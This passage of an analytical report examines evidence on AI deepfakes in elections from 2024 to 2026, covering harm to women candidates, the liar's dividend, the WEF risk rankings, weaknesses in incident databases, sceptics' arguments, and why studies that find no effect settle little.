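Sexual deepfakes harm women candidates whatever the election result. *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity* (Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), a study of the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico for International IDEA, found that demeaning and non-consensual AI content disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. Brazilian court rulings and a Bangladeshi non-profit's findings also document such images.

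Research on voters would miss much of this harm, even with perfect records of every vote. If a woman withdraws from a council race after somebody sends a fake nude picture of her around the town, no survey can measure whether the picture cost her votes, because she is no longer on the ballot. Another woman who sees this and decides not to stand next time will not appear in any data about the election.

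Rules designed to stop voters being deceived do little for these victims. An AI label on a sexual image does not make it less humiliating, and a correction may draw more attention to it. Victims need to have the image removed quickly and to be able to hold its maker responsible, without having to prove that anyone believed it. Abbas and colleagues report that since 2023, new regulation has increasingly focused on victims' rights, platforms' systems and marks that show where content came from.

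### A finance minister's recordings

The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney coined the term *liar's dividend* in 2019, according to CIVICUS. A case from Tamil Nadu, in southern India, shows how a politician can try to benefit by calling a recording fake. In April 2023 the state leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party released two recordings in which a voice like that of Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the state's finance minister, accused people in the minister's own party of illegally amassing a fortune. Rajan said the recordings were fabricated and pointed to how easily machines could now generate such audio. The news site Rest of World asked forensic specialists to examine both clips. They judged the second genuine and were less sure about the first.

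The specialists' findings make this one of the better-documented examples, but they do not show that the excuse worked. Rajan lost the finance ministry within weeks, although he stayed in the cabinet. Apparently no published survey has measured whether voters accepted his explanation. The following January, his party showed its AI likeness of M. Karunanidhi. Voters who have seen a convincing clone of one politician have more reason to believe another politician who says a recording of him is fake.

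Other denials are impossible to classify as either examples of the liar's dividend or truthful responses by victims of forgery. Anies Baswedan's campaign in Indonesia called a damaging recording an AI fake, and Taiwanese police could not establish whether a video of a vice premier was real. Such cases may be common, because politicians gain most from denials that nobody can test.

Public awareness of deepfakes can help voters resist forgeries, but it can also help politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake. CIVICUS lists awareness among the factors that may have limited deepfakes in 2024. It cites a 2023 Ipsos survey of over 21,000 people in 29 countries, in which 89% of Indonesians and 74% of Brazilians agreed that AI makes realistic fake news easier to produce. Campaigns that only teach people to distrust recordings could increase both effects. Teaching people how to check where a recording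 came from would be more useful, because a genuine recording may have an original file or a witness who can confirm it.

### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the following two years. It named the coming elections in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. Newslaundry reported in *Misinformation is biggest short-term risk for India, suggests WEF report* (2024) that India topped the list of countries facing this risk.

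The ranking came from a survey and did not draw on election cases. According to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, 1,490 experts from business, academia, government and civil society rated how severe each risk would be over several periods. They answered before any of the named countries had voted, so the ranking reflects what well-informed people feared in late 2023, when the Slovak recording was recent news.

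The category also covers all other false information, including ordinary lies and cheapfakes. India's top ranking could therefore be right even though only about 1% of viral WhatsApp pictures and videos were AI-made. The WhatsApp finding contradicts a narrower idea that the ranking did not test, that AI would be the main source of falsehoods in India's election.

Misinformation ranked first again in 2025. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), it fell to second in the two-year ranking, behind conflict over trade and sanctions, which rose eight places to first. It ranked fifth for 2026 itself, with 7% of respondents choosing it as the top risk, and fourth over ten years.

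The separate entry "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The Forum suggests that respondents either see AI's dangers as distant or count them under other risks, such as misinformation. The ranking does not show how much of the concern about misinformation is concern about AI.

The limited effects reported from 2024 may have had little to do with the lower ranking in 2026, because a risk can drop when another one grows. The new videos in Bangladesh and Taiwan cannot show whether the ranking is right. The ranking is still influential as a statement of fact. Abbas and colleagues, for example, cite the 2026 edition in their opening sentence on why false information matters.

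### What the incident counts rely on

IPIE (2025) reported in its press release that 80% of the 50 countries in its media-based database had at least one incident. It reported that 90% of incidents involved creating content, and also found that 69% played a harmful role in the election.

According to the summary of IPIE's technical paper, more than two-thirds of incidents "were described as having a harmful role", so the 69% figure measures how people portrayed the incidents. Journalists are more likely to cover a forged confession than a clearly labelled translation, which would raise the harmful share even if ordinary uses were far more common. The panel acknowledges that it remains difficult to measure the impact of any technology on a particular election.

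The database also misses most of the content that election authorities find. South Korea's election commission made 388 requests to delete campaign deepfakes for the April 2024 legislative election alone, almost twice the IPIE's total of 215 incidents for 50 countries. India and the United States had 30 incidents each, according to CIVICUS, so these two countries, both with large press corps, accounted for 28% of the total. The evidence from 2026 strengthens the panel's claim that campaigns and their supporters around the world use generative AI, but the 69% figure can't be updated because nobody has repeated the count.

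CIVICUS concludes that the feared "deepfake election" did not happen in 2024. It relies on the IPIE, the 78 *WIRED* cases, Meta's figure of less than 1%, and its own studies of Namibia, Ecuador, Singapore and Germany. The table includes no cases from those four countries. CIVICUS also mislabels the IPIE's 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation and gives the total as 251 in one place.

The Namibian study shows how definitions can affect such conclusions. CIVICUS reports no verified deepfakes in the country's 2024 election and describes a picture of the candidate Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah collapsing at a rally as a cheapfake, but the picture's caption calls it an AI-generated image or deepfake. If AI made the picture and it looked realistic, the election had at least one deepfake.

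CIVICUS also argues that the warnings before 2024 may have helped limit the damage by prompting platforms, governments and civil society groups to prepare. This is plausible for Taiwan, though nobody has measured it. If it is true, relaxing those precautions because little happened would be a mistake. *Brave New Ballot*, an announcement from IFES, a non-profit that supports election administration, also warns against becoming less vigilant because the effects in 2024 were limited, citing the volume and pervasiveness of synthetic content.

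Several of these assessments share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reports would be. Simon and Altay cite Meta's figure, the *WIRED* cases and the Indian WhatsApp study. CIVICUS cites Meta, the *WIRED* cases, and Simon and Altay.

### The sceptics' case after 2026

Simon and Altay argue that researchers already had good reasons to expect small effects, because most voters have long-standing loyalties, people change their minds slowly, and campaigns struggle to get attention. They cite a combined analysis of 40 American field experiments on campaign contact and advertising that estimated an average effect of zero on general election choices. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout or candidate favourability.

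Simon and Altay think the evidence from 2024 fits that expectation. Besides Meta's figure and the Indian study, they cite the low share in Bangladesh, 16 viral cases in the British general election, and South African findings that the few AI items were crude. They treat Slovakia as a case where social divisions explain more than the recording does, and note that campaigns used AI openly in Argentina's 2023 presidential race. They conclude that the evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects" but not subtler influence. They limit their argument to broadly democratic systems, so it applies less well to Rwanda, or to a Pakistani election in which the state had jailed a party's leader.

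Their cases are out of date on AI's share of fact-checkers' files, which rose in India in 2025 and was much higher in Bangladesh's 2026 election than the estimate they cite for 2024. But their reasons for expecting weak persuasion do not depend on that share. Even ten times as many videos would compete for the same viewers, many of whom already support the party the videos praise.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue instead that AI adds little to what forgers could already do. For each of the 39 deceptive cases in the *WIRED* collection, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Of the countries this report covers in detail, they mention India, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They report that cheapfakes were over 20 times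 as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh in 2024.

The estimate holds for a single item but not for hundreds. In 15 days, 21 Bangladeshi pages and profiles posted 576 AI videos on Facebook. Making them with actors would have cost about $115,000, assuming $200 each. A national party could afford that, but a local supporter running a few pages could not. The clearest change since 2024 is that people with little money now produce this content daily.

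Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that misinformation succeeds mostly with people who want to believe it, so producing more of it changes little. This fits the Slovak recording, which spread among people who already distrusted Michal Šimečka, but it fits false withdrawals less well. The fake video of Mauricio Macri was aimed at his own party's voters, who did not want to hear that their candidate had withdrawn, and the boycott audio in Pakistan was aimed at Imran Khan's supporters. Such forgeries exploit trust in a leader rather than hostility towards him, so the demand for flattering or hostile falsehoods does not predict how well they work.

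Daepp and colleagues dispute the usual explanation for why forgeries were scarce, which stresses the quality, cost and distribution of deepfakes. They cite earlier work by Simon and by Kapoor and Narayanan as examples. They put more weight on creators' fear of legal trouble and lost reputation, and on the social context that determines whether content catches on.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If cost and distribution are the constraints, cheaper tools or larger audiences should increase deception. If creators hold back out of fear, deception should increase wherever people can post anonymously or authorities rarely punish anyone. In Bangladesh, tools improved while enforcement was weak, so the increase there fits both explanations. A better test would compare regions of one country that have the same tools but different levels of enforcement.

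### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI by an international group of experts, covers elections only within a wider discussion of manipulation. Most of its evidence comes from experiments. In one experiment with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by people. Another study suggests that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adds about 1.8 points to its persuasiveness.

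The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited systematic evidence that, outside the laboratory, AI manipulation is widespread or works better than content made by people. It cites investigations by AI companies that found little sign that people widely shared the material, and an estimate that AI made only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. It suggests several reasons, including that distributing content often costs more than making it, that changing one's mind has greater consequences in real life than in an experiment, and that voters hear competing views.

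The report appeared in February 2026, the month Bangladesh voted. Evidence from that election and from Taiwan changes the finding about sharing more than the finding about effectiveness. Much of the election content that AI companies have exposed was text with few readers, as in Ghana and the Philippines, but some videos have had millions of views. It is still unknown whether those videos changed more minds than equivalent human-made videos would have.

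The report also finds that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation. This matters for India and Brazil, whose rules rely heavily on labels.

### How much a finding of no effect should change anyone's mind

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that a fake swung a given election, and a study then finds no effect. The calculation below uses invented numbers and assumes that the study never reports a swing that did not happen.

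Imagine 1,000 such elections. A fake swung 100 of them and made no difference to the result in the other 900. If studies detect a real swing only 20% of the time, they miss 80 of the 100. Researchers would therefore report no effect in 980 elections, and a fake would have swung 80 of these:

80 ÷ (80 + 900) = 8.2%

If studies detect a real swing 90% of the time, they miss only 10:

10 ÷ (10 + 900) = 1.1%

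A weak study therefore lowers the estimate only slightly, from 10% to 8.2%, while a strong one nearly settles the question. Someone who started at 1% would end at 0.8% after the weak study, and would disagree with someone who started at 10% almost as much as before. If nobody studied an election, both should keep their original estimates.

Most of the cases in the table resemble the weak study, and several had no study of votes. In Slovakia, the last pollsters finished their interviews before the recording appeared. In Pakistan, a disputed count and a phone shutdown obscured any effect of the boycott audio. Researchers counted reactions to the Ghanaian and Philippine comments but did not survey readers. Becker Castellaro and colleagues expect that a clear causal link between AI and a change in an election would be nearly impossible to establish in most cases.

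Sample size is another obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in support for a party with about half the vote, by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need roughly 39,000 people who saw the fake and as many who did not. The last Slovak poll by the agency Focus interviewed 1,017 people. An ordinary survey would almost certainly miss a one-point change, even though a change of that size can decide a close election.

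The chance of detecting an effect also depends on its size. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, even poor data would have shown gaps between polls and results. This is a good argument about a ten-point swing in a national election, where 90% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of detection. It is a weak argument about a Bangladeshi constituency where a false report that a candidate had withdrawn could change the result by moving 1,500 votes.

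Reach figures can sometimes show that a large effect is unlikely when effect studies cannot, because a fake that hardly anyone sees cannot swing many votes. In Canada, synthetic images had such a small share of views on X that they are unlikely to have had a large effect through that platform, even if they strongly influenced the people who saw them. The view totals from Bangladesh and Taiwan in 2026 are too large to rule out an effect this way.
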